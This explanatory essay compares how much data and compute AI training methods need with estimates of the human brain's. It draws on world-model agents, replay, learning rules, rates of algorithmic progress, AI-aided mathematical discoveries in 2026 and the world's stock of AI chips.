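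*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which trains three networks together. The world model compresses each image into a short code, then uses the agent's action to predict the next code and any reward. The actor network chooses actions and learns from imagined sequences of 16 steps. The critic network estimates how much reward would follow after those steps.

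The team tested DreamerV3 on Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. Finding a diamond requires a chain of 12 items. Without human demonstrations, every DreamerV3 agent found one within 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours of play. An experienced person finds a diamond in about 20 minutes.

Training DreamerV3 took nine days on one Nvidia A100, a chip about a third as fast as an H100. An earlier system, OpenAI's VPT, learned partly from human play and used 720 GPUs for nine days. DreamerV3 had an easier task, with simpler controls and blocks that were easier to break, but its compute was still modest. Nine days at an A100's peak speed is about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly half of what a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs in 1,400 hours. A person would need less time than that. At that rate, someone who learned in 50 hours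 would use about a thirteenth as much compute as DreamerV3.

DreamerV3 also simulates only 16 steps ahead, which is less than a second of Minecraft. People plan in larger chunks, such as "drive to the airport", without imagining each turn of the wheel. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calls this temporal abstraction, considers it crucial to how people learn from so little data, and knows of few AI systems that do it. Temporal abstraction could save compute too, because a long plan would need only a few simulated steps.

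Dreamer 4, the successor that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, never plays the real game while it learns. It starts with 2,541 hours of recorded human play and learns to predict what happens next. It then learns to imitate the players, and finally practises inside its own world model. The researchers tested it in 1,000 hour-long games:

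- It found diamonds in 0.7% of games and made an iron pickaxe, a late step on the way to diamonds, in 29%.
- An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.
- A version of VPT trained on 270,000 hours of video made sticks, a very early step, in 53% and seldom got further.

The researchers gave Dreamer 4 some help with planning by prompting it with a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks. Its world model needed little information about the players' actions. With keyboard and mouse records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions 85% to 100% as well as it did with records for all 2,541, depending on the measure. Future systems could therefore learn mostly from ordinary video.

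This kind of imagination takes a lot of compute. Dreamer 4 represents each frame with 256 tokens and runs a network of 1.6 billion parameters four times to predict it. At 20 frames per second and 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one imagined game takes about 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, two-thirds of Byrnes's limit for an entire brain. If his limit is right, people must imagine in far less detail than this.

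### Planning with a learned model

EfficientZero V2 uses its world model to look ahead before it acts. It considers several actions, imagines what would follow from each, and spends more of its search on the promising ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. They scored each game on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1:

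score = (agent's points − random points) / (human points − random points)

EfficientZero V2's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, but it beat the human on only 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores, such as nearly 14 on Breakout, pulled up the mean. On Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it got 100 points, compared with almost 70,000 for the human.

It also did badly on games with large mazes, and newer agents still do. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best agent averaged about 1,200 points on Alien and 290 on Amidar, while humans scored about 7,100 and 1,700.

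Planning doesn't have to take much compute. On simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 scored about as well as TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a world model. On one of these tasks, Wang's team found that EfficientZero V2 used nearly 800 times fewer FLOP per decision. It predicted 32 future states, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. But the two took similar amounts of time to train, so this reduction applies mainly to running the agent.

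The compute needed for training also depends heavily on how a system represents the world. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 trains in 4 to 4.5 hours per game on one RTX 3090, a gaming card. DIAMOND, which generates detailed images, takes 145 to 150 hours with the same amount of game experience.

Several systems from 2026 try to make imagination cheaper or use it where it pays off:

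- *WISE* (2026) describes a method for training robots that imagines outcomes only at moments when the robot's interaction with objects matters, and skips the rest.
- In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), agents imagine compact codes instead of images. They used fewer GPU-hours in total than agents trained with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that have no world model. The total covers only the reinforcement learning, not the earlier pretraining.
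- *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses an LLM to predict how well an AI agent's solution to a research task would score. This replaces the slow step of running the solution, though the predictions can be wrong.

Whether predicting an outcome saves compute depends on how much compute the real experience would take. Predicting the result of a training run can take far less compute than carrying it out. But running a simple computer command usually takes less compute than using a large network to predict its result.

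A general AI would also need one world model that covers many situations. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained a single model on the Atari games and reached a mean score of 1.10, compared with 1.14 for STORM, an agent that uses a separate model for each game. Sharing a model halved the storage but didn't make the games easier to learn.

### Replaying past experience

After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a region important for memory, often fire again in the same order while the rat rests or sleeps. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps the brain learn more from each experience. AI systems do something similar by storing past moments and training on them repeatedly.

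*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues) describes BBF, an Atari agent that uses replay heavily. DQN, an agent from 2015, updates its network once every four actions, while BBF makes eight updates per action. In both agents, each update uses 32 stored moments, so BBF revisits a typical moment 256 times and DQN only 8 times.

With two hours of play per game, BBF roughly matched what DQN achieved with 256 hours. It also made only about a quarter as many updates in total, but each update trained a much larger network, so BBF probably used more FLOP overall.

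BBF performed about as well as the original EfficientZero without planning or practising in imagination, as EfficientZero does. It trained in 10 hours on half an A100, while EfficientZero took 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 processor cores. Both agents learn to predict their own future internal codes, and both reuse each moment a similar number of times. So, at least on these games, prediction and replay may explain much of the data efficiency that people attribute to imagination.

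EfficientZero V2 learns more from replayed experience by searching again from old moments with its latest world model. This lets it learn something new, an hour later, from a mistake it made in its first few minutes. The extra searches also add compute, because each one requires more imagined steps.

### Curiosity and choosing what to learn

In some games, an agent that acts at random almost never gets a reward, so it has little to learn from. Curiosity rewards help because the agent gets them for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. Babies look longer at events that surprise them, which suggests people have a similar drive.

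Agent57 used novelty rewards to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier agents had failed. But it needed 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years of play (Dorner, 2021, *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*). A 2022 agent learned 200 times faster, though Schwarzer and colleagues note that it still used far more than two hours of data.

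Measuring novelty takes little compute compared with the experience it can save, so curiosity could in principle save both data and compute. Agent57 shows that curiosity makes some tasks possible, but not that it reduces the data or compute they need.

Learners can also save data by choosing what to ask. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and you want to find its melting point to within one degree. You would need roughly 1,000 tests if you picked temperatures at random. If you always test the middle of the remaining range, you need only 10, because each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024.

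*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that this kind of choice could in theory explain the whole gap between people and AI, but probably doesn't, because children watch the same video hundreds of times and explore computer games largely at random. Branwen recalls spending weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit because the sound was funny.

People also get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas pretraining teaches an LLM from text that people wrote without regard to the LLM's mistakes. Another commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects that more training on models' own attempts will save data and allow smaller models. Dreamer 4 gives some support for this, because practising its own actions made it more successful than imitation alone, with the largest gain on the hardest items. But generating those attempts takes extra compute.

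### Continual learning

A person who learns a new job doesn't have to relearn how to read. Neural networks can keep learning too, but training on new material often overwrites what they learned earlier. According to one long-standing theory, the brain avoids this with two memory systems. The hippocampus stores recent events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which changes slowly enough to keep its older knowledge.

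Networks can also learn too much from their earliest experience and then adapt poorly. To prevent this, BBF repeatedly resets much of its network and retrains it on stored experience. That works when the agent's whole history is two hours long, but retraining on decades of experience would take a great deal of compute.

Continual learning could save compute over several generations of AI, because developers wouldn't need to train each new model from scratch. It would save less compute on the first model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that a system capable of continual learning might learn from few real interactions, but only by using far more compute on each, because it would have to update its world model, replay old events and imagine new ones as it worked.

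### Sparse activity and very large networks

Most neurons are silent at any given moment, which is the main reason Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is low. Many LLMs use a coarser version of this sparse activity, called a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. GPUs handle this well because they can still process large blocks of numbers, but, as Cannell pointed out, they are bad at the brain's scattered activity.

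Sparse activity saves compute. It may also reduce the data needed, because it makes very large networks practical to run, and larger networks can learn from less data. When Hafner and colleagues increased DreamerV3 from 12 million to 400 million parameters, the larger versions scored higher and needed less experience. But a larger network isn't enough by itself. BBF's predecessor got much worse when researchers enlarged its network, and BBF avoided this only with several changes to the training method.

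Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that the brain trains an enormous network on a small, varied set of data, making very large changes to the network at each step. These changes would make the network forget most details, but they might also "catapult" it towards general solutions that smaller changes would miss. That could explain why people remember so little text but often apply ideas better than LLMs do.

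If this is right, the method would save both data and compute. Branwen proposes testing the idea by training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, then checking whether they resist misleading inputs and do arithmetic reliably. He rates it as "unlikely".

### Learning rules

LLMs learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. The brain probably can't do exactly this, because the signals would have to travel through connections that matched the forward ones, and many layers would have to coordinate their changes. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for local learning rules, in which each synapse changes using only signals it could plausibly receive.

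In predictive coding, each layer of neurons tries to predict the activity of the next. If x_l is the activity of layer l, W_l is the set of connection strengths leading into it and f describes how neurons respond, the total prediction error is

F = ½ × Σ ‖x_l − f(W_l × x_(l−1))‖²

During training, the program fixes the input at one end of the network and the correct answer at the other, and lets the activity in between settle until F is as small as possible. Each connection then changes according to the activity and error at its two ends.

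Equilibrium propagation also lets the network settle, but does so twice. It starts with only the input fixed, which gives neurons i and j the activities s_i and s_j. The program then nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, and the activities settle at new values, s′_i and s′_j. If β is the strength of the nudge, the connection between the two neurons changes in proportion to

(s′_i × s′_j − s_i × s_j) / β

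Both methods are hard to scale up. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports competitive results on simple tasks with more than 100 layers, but describes large datasets as the main challenge. Both methods also need repeated calculations to settle before each update, so they usually need more compute than backpropagation on a GPU.

Newer evidence suggests that predictive coding may do almost the same thing as backpropagation. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves this for simplified networks that are much wider than they are deep. With suitable scaling, the changes to the connections become the same under both methods once the activity has settled. The two methods also agreed closely in experiments on more realistic networks, including transformers.

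The brain is also much wider than it is deep, which suggests how it might approximate backpropagation. But a rule that adjusts connections in the same way as backpropagation would learn no more from each example, so it can't explain why people need less data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that every proposed biological rule has so far at best roughly matched backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, has suggested that GPT-4 may have a better learning algorithm than people do. If the brain has an algorithmic advantage, it more likely comes from what the brain predicts, how its parts fit together or what it finds rewarding than from its learning rule.

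### Energy efficiency

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is evidence that it uses little energy per operation, not that intelligence needs few FLOP. If the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 5 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. An H100 uses about 700 watts and performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at peak speed, so the brain does about 4 to 35 times as much with the same energy. Neuromorphic chips are designed to close this gap by imitating neurons in hardware. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it and compute mostly when signals arrive. Local learning rules suit them because each connection needs only nearby signals. Such chips could cut electricity use and avoid multiplying by zero, but they wouldn't reduce the number of useful operations that a learning algorithm needs. Byrnes's claim doesn't depend on them, since it is about chips that people already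 own.

### Do savings in data have to cost compute?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of these mechanisms reduce the data needed by using more compute on each example. Imagination, search, replay and larger networks all do this. If they explain how people learn from so little data, the brain's data efficiency is no reason to expect an algorithm that also needs far less compute. The essay accepts that some improvements reduce both data and compute, but predicts that these will become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones.

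The DreamerV3 results fit this argument. Hafner and colleagues present larger models and more updates per step as ways to use extra compute to learn from less data. Dorner found that the data needed to reach a given Atari score halved every 10 to 18 months, but some of that progress may also have come from larger networks and repeated training on the same data.

However, better designs can greatly reduce the compute needed to save a given amount of data, as shown by the differences between DreamerV3 and DIAMOND and between BBF and EfficientZero. The 2026 agents that simulate experience in compact codes also reduced total compute. So the pattern holds for current methods but doesn't set a limit on future ones.

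Byrnes replies that imagined practice should count as experience when comparing AI with people, as in his AlphaZero example. EfficientZero V2 makes about 100,000 updates per game, each using 256 stored moments, and imagines 16 steps from each moment. That comes to at least 400 million imagined steps, or about ten months of non-stop play, compared with two hours of real play. If those steps count as experience, as Byrnes proposes, such agents haven't matched human efficiency.

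Byrnes thinks imagined experience, like replayed memories, mostly replaces sensory input instead of adding to it. Sleep may be an exception, because the brain receives little sensory input then. But even someone who replayed memories at 20 times normal speed for all eight hours of sleep would gain only ten times the experience of their 16 waking hours. By comparison, EfficientZero V2 generates about 4,000 times as much imagined experience as it gets from playing. A commenter asked whether people might unconsciously run simulations orders of magnitude faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

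More importantly, his case rests mainly on the brain's FLOP/s, which already include any replay, planning and imagination. The trade-off between data and compute therefore can't raise his estimate of the compute needed for a lifetime of learning. It can only show that the substitutes engineers have found so far use more compute.

Whether BBF uses more compute than a person to learn a game depends on the estimate of how fast the brain computes. Training BBF on one game takes up to 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about eight times what a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s performs in two hours. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, BBF uses slightly less compute than the person, though the person also has years of prior learning.

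According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes thinks most of the gap comes from an undiscovered kind of model-based reinforcement learning. If so, the compute used by Dreamer or EfficientZero is a poor guide to how much the brain's method needs, though their successes are weak evidence that a method needing little compute exists. The essay predicts that human-like learning will need more compute in some form, because the real world is so much larger than a video game, but concedes that this prediction may reflect a lack of imagination about other possible algorithms.

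## Is deep learning closing the gap, or could a large jump remain hidden?

Training that takes only as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime could arrive in two ways. Developers might keep improving deep learning until it needs that little, or someone might discover a different algorithm that needs little compute from the start. Byrnes expects the second. Past progress in training LLMs is a fair guide to how soon the first could happen, but a much weaker guide to the second.

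### Measuring progress

Researchers compare training methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same result, such as a test score or a given error at predicting text. If an old method takes C FLOP and a new one takes C / f, then f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated this gain from hundreds of published language models. They found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. They estimated a 22,000-fold reduction from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small networks and removed or replaced one component at a time (ablation).

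Most of the tested changes individually saved less than half the compute. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, including the gain from switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives a factor of 21.7, so estimating total progress that way can exaggerate it.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target that required larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, switching to transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes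 make up 88% of the progress the researchers can account for.

This makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. A company that adopted transformers and then kept buying chips would appear to improve its algorithms every year, even if it invented nothing more. However, Gundlach's team ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, so, as an Epoch AI newsletter points out, they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

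*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5 on a network with 165 million parameters. The paper estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 or more when there is enough compute to benefit from it.

### From 30% a year to 60-fold

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have made training about ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the gain from transformers themselves. He estimates that mixtures of experts contributed a factor of two or three, five other changes that Gundlach's team examined contributed less than 1.5, and tricks the team left out contributed perhaps two. He doesn't count better data or methods for handling long texts. He also excludes work that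 fits training to particular chips, because a chip can never run at more than 100% of its capacity. He wrote the essay quickly and calls himself "not remotely an expert" on the topic.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from multiplying a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. Many other combinations would also give 600.

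A contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible on eight H100s gives some support to the idea of a ceiling. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. It barely moved until July, and then three months of work brought it down to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

Other estimates are much higher. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, its chip utilization may drop from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. An outsider would record only the extra chips, but the company might also count the restored utilization as algorithmic progress.

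One guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes gains from better data and from training after pretraining. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by changes to the network alone. The newsletter attributes much of the gain to data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities while using 3% of its training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first.

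The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, studied how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones. For each of several levels on an index of benchmarks, it tracked the least compute any model had used so far to reach that level. This minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

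One critic objected that the estimate started from inefficient baselines. Meta and xAI probably used extra compute on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 to make up for weaker methods, so later models could match them with less compute without any new invention. Removing both models lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16, so those two models don't explain the result. But the method is very sensitive to individual models. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

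These rates imply very different times to close the gap. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, closing a G-fold gap takes log G / log r years. The table uses the thousandfold gap between GPT-4's training compute and Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP. It also uses a 50,000-fold gap, which would apply if the first AGI took 10^27 FLOP to train, twice as much as Grok 4.

| Yearly improvement | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 50,000-fold gap |
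|---|---|---|
| 30% (Byrnes) | 26 | 41 |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 6 | 10 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 3 | 5 |
| 30 times (between MIRI's two results) | 2 | 3 |

Closing the first gap would let someone train a model as good as GPT-4 with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but not AGI. The faster rates depend partly on distillation, which helps followers catch up but can't reduce the compute needed to train the first model at a given level. Gains that grow with scale mostly improve large training runs, so they may not help small ones much. So a large fall in the compute needed to train AGI from scratch will probably take longer than the last two rows suggest.

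### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Data efficiency is easier to test, since researchers can fix the amount of text and see which method learns most from it. The best system Kim and colleagues built averaged the predictions of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, and needed 3.75 times less data than the standard method. They estimated that the saving would reach fivefold in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large networks.

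The system doesn't have to stay that large. One small network trained partly on text generated by eight networks of the same size kept 83% of the benefit. The team also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on 73 billion.

Kim's team used a lot of compute for so little text. If each of the five networks read the 200 million tokens 16 times, as the team's rule for such groups implies, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. However, a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s would perform that many operations in 16 days, so this experiment, like BabyLM, used far less compute than a brain does during childhood.

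Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest that limits training data to 100 million tokens of web text but doesn't limit compute. Within a few weeks, ten networks totaling 18 billion parameters matched what the standard method achieves with a billion tokens. This quick progress suggests researchers had previously made little effort to save data, because more text was usually available.

The contest's data savings take much more compute. One track allows an hour on eight H100s, which Q Labs says is 100 times the compute of a single pass through the text with the standard method. The starting program runs for 47 minutes and reaches an error of 3.40. By the contest's reference figures, listed in *q0* (2026), the standard method would need almost 390 million tokens to reach the same error. So a fourfold saving in data takes roughly 80 times the compute of that single pass, while reading four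 times as much text with a network four times as large would take only 16 times.

Another approach is to generate more text from existing text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, and used it to produce new documents for pretraining. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of real and generated text, using only 10 billion unique tokens of real text.

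On question-answering tests, the model trained on the mixture scored 2.3 percentage points higher than one trained on the real text repeated 20 times. Using 20 times as much real text instead raised the score by 5.5 points, so the generated documents achieved 42% of that gain. In a larger experiment with a trillion training tokens, they achieved 48%. Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the final training run, but the whole procedure took considerably more compute than repetition because the model that wrote the new documents also had to be pretrained. In the smaller experiment, 15% of the generated documents had factual mistakes, compared with 2% of the real ones.

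*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported savings in both data and compute. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to their neighbours. Before showing language models any text, the team trained them to predict how these grids would change, using a new random rule for each grid. A model could predict the changes only by working out the rule from the examples in its input, which might be good practice for reading.

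After 164 million tokens of this practice, the models learned from text 1.3 to 1.6 times faster and reached up to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Practice on the grids helped more than practice on ordinary text.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% gain from training on grids before text, but it disappeared when they chose better random starting values for the numbers that represent each token. With equal total compute, training on grids first never beat training only on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Their models also gradually lost what they had learned from the grids.

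Stern's team did find a benefit when the practice was added to normal training and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as many as a child hears, but the benefit disappeared by a billion tokens. Good starting assumptions may therefore matter most when data is as scarce as it is for a child, which fits the evidence on human priors. However, the improvement was small and took extra compute.

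These experiments reduced the amount of data deep learning needs by single-digit factors, or by a factor of about ten with a lot of extra compute. But even the most cautious comparisons found that LLMs use hundreds of times as much data as people.

### Would someone have found a much cheaper method already?

People most often doubt that a thousandfold better algorithm exists because nobody has found one, despite the enormous rewards for doing so. Epoch AI's newsletter makes this argument about any software improvement that would greatly raise AI's abilities without more training compute.

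The argument is stronger for Byrnes's algorithm than for most others because the hardware to test it would be cheap. Ten H100s at peak speed could perform two years of a brain's computation, at 10^14 FLOP/s, in about a week. If a program started from nothing and talked like a two-year-old after a week of training, its inventors could easily get attention. Many universities and small companies could have run this experiment.

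In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes replied with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was proposed in 1859, and mathematicians had still not proved it when he wrote. The example shows that many able people can search for something for a very long time without finding it, even if it exists.

Byrnes also distinguishes between improving an approach and replacing it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes a view he associates with Christiano, that researchers quickly get close to the best performance an approach allows. The opposing view is that every approach has many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks the history of LLMs supports the first view, though he doesn't consider it very strong evidence. If he is right, further work on LLMs won't reduce compute requirements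 a thousandfold, but we also can't infer much from the limits of LLMs about what a different approach could do.

The transformer is a precedent for a large improvement going unused for two decades. LSTMs date from 1997, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that transformers were about 77 times more efficient than LSTMs at the scale of 2017's training runs. Byrnes expects an improvement more than ten times larger than that.

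Transformers were also easy to miss because much of their advantage appears only at scale. Josephson gives another example, multi-query attention, which saves memory. It looked unimpressive on the small models of 2019 but later became important in large ones. Scale can't explain why Byrnes's algorithm would remain undiscovered, since it is supposed to work on little hardware. A better explanation for him is that a version missing one important part would hardly work at all, so researchers could come close without noticing.

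### The discoveries of 2026

The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

A discovery in October is a closer parallel to Byrnes's missing algorithm. In the 3-SAT problem, you have n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

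AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

These discoveries weaken the objection that if a better learning algorithm existed, someone would already have found it. Experts had studied 3-SAT for decades and built theories on the assumption that no algorithm like the new one existed. Once they knew it did, they could quickly simplify the argument. A compact idea can evidently go unnoticed in a large and capable field, and AI can now find some of these ideas.

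But this doesn't make any particular hidden idea likely. People hear more about the problems AI solves than about its failed attempts, and whether P equals NP remains an open question. The mathematical problems also had exact statements, and a computer could check the answers. Nobody has stated the problem of learning like a brain so precisely, and testing a proposed solution means training a system and seeing what it can do.

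The new algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't reduce the compute needed to train AI. The result is asymptotic, which means it describes how running time grows as problems become very large. For example, a hypothetical algorithm might take 2^(n / log₂ n) steps. That number grows more slowly than any exponential, but at n = 1,000 it is still about 2^100, far too many steps for any computer.

Another result seems more relevant to training, because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n^3 operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that about n^2.25 operations are enough for very large matrices, and that no method can do better.

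For n = 10,000, that would reduce the number of operations from 10^12 to 10^9, a thousandfold saving. But the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, which could be enormous. Researchers have known methods with exponents below 2.4 for decades, but developers don't train networks with them because the constants are far too large. If someone made the new method practical, it would reduce the compute needed for both LLMs and any rival that relies on large matrices.

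### Could LLMs get there first?

Byrnes expects LLMs to fall short of AGI and a different kind of AI to succeed. That premise is harder to defend than it was in June 2025. His standard for human-level AGI was doing science as well as von Neumann, and LLMs have since helped settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

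Progress on ordinary work has also been rapid. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Byrnes can reply that these successes fit his view of what LLMs do well. In mathematics and programming, LLMs can practice endlessly on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Even the best agent still fails on most freelance projects. In these examples, no LLM learned a new profession over months, with only as much experience as a person gets, and retained what it learned. But LLMs have done original research despite learning slowly, so a lack of human-like learning is no longer a good reason to think they can't reach AGI.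 Even if LLMs do reach AGI, an algorithm that needs far less compute could still exist.

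## How many human brains could the world's AI chips match?

If someone discovered a brain-like algorithm tomorrow, it would run on chips that already exist. The number of minds those chips could support depends on how many chips there are, how fast a brain computes and how much data each mind must store. Researchers know the number of chips to within about a factor of two, but their estimates of the other two quantities differ by factors of a thousand or more.

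### Counting the chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At full power the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, while 15 million human brains use 0.3 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives a higher total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for all chips sold by the end of 2025. The January count probably stopped a few months earlier, since the May article gives a total of 16 million for chips sold by the end of September. New chips take three to six months to install, so only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of the year.

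The stock has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Growth has slowed a little, to 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Applying these two rates to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives about 50 to 60 million by December 2026. A figure from July roughly agrees. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites come to 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's total, which implies a total of 44 million, though the 12 million includes unfinished sites.

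Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's theoretical peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100 itself performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers. The conversions below use the 16-bit speed and would double if a brain-like algorithm could work with 8-bit numbers.

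The count covers only the largest chip designers and doesn't subtract chips no longer in service. It also omits gaming cards, as Epoch AI notes in its methodology, and these matter most to Byrnes's argument. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he mentions that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. At 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, those cards could match about 100,000 brains. Even 10 million such cards would add only about 6% to the January total, but they would belong to millions of people.

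### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The chips are also physically concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the total in September 2026. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Smugglers brought in some of China's share despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

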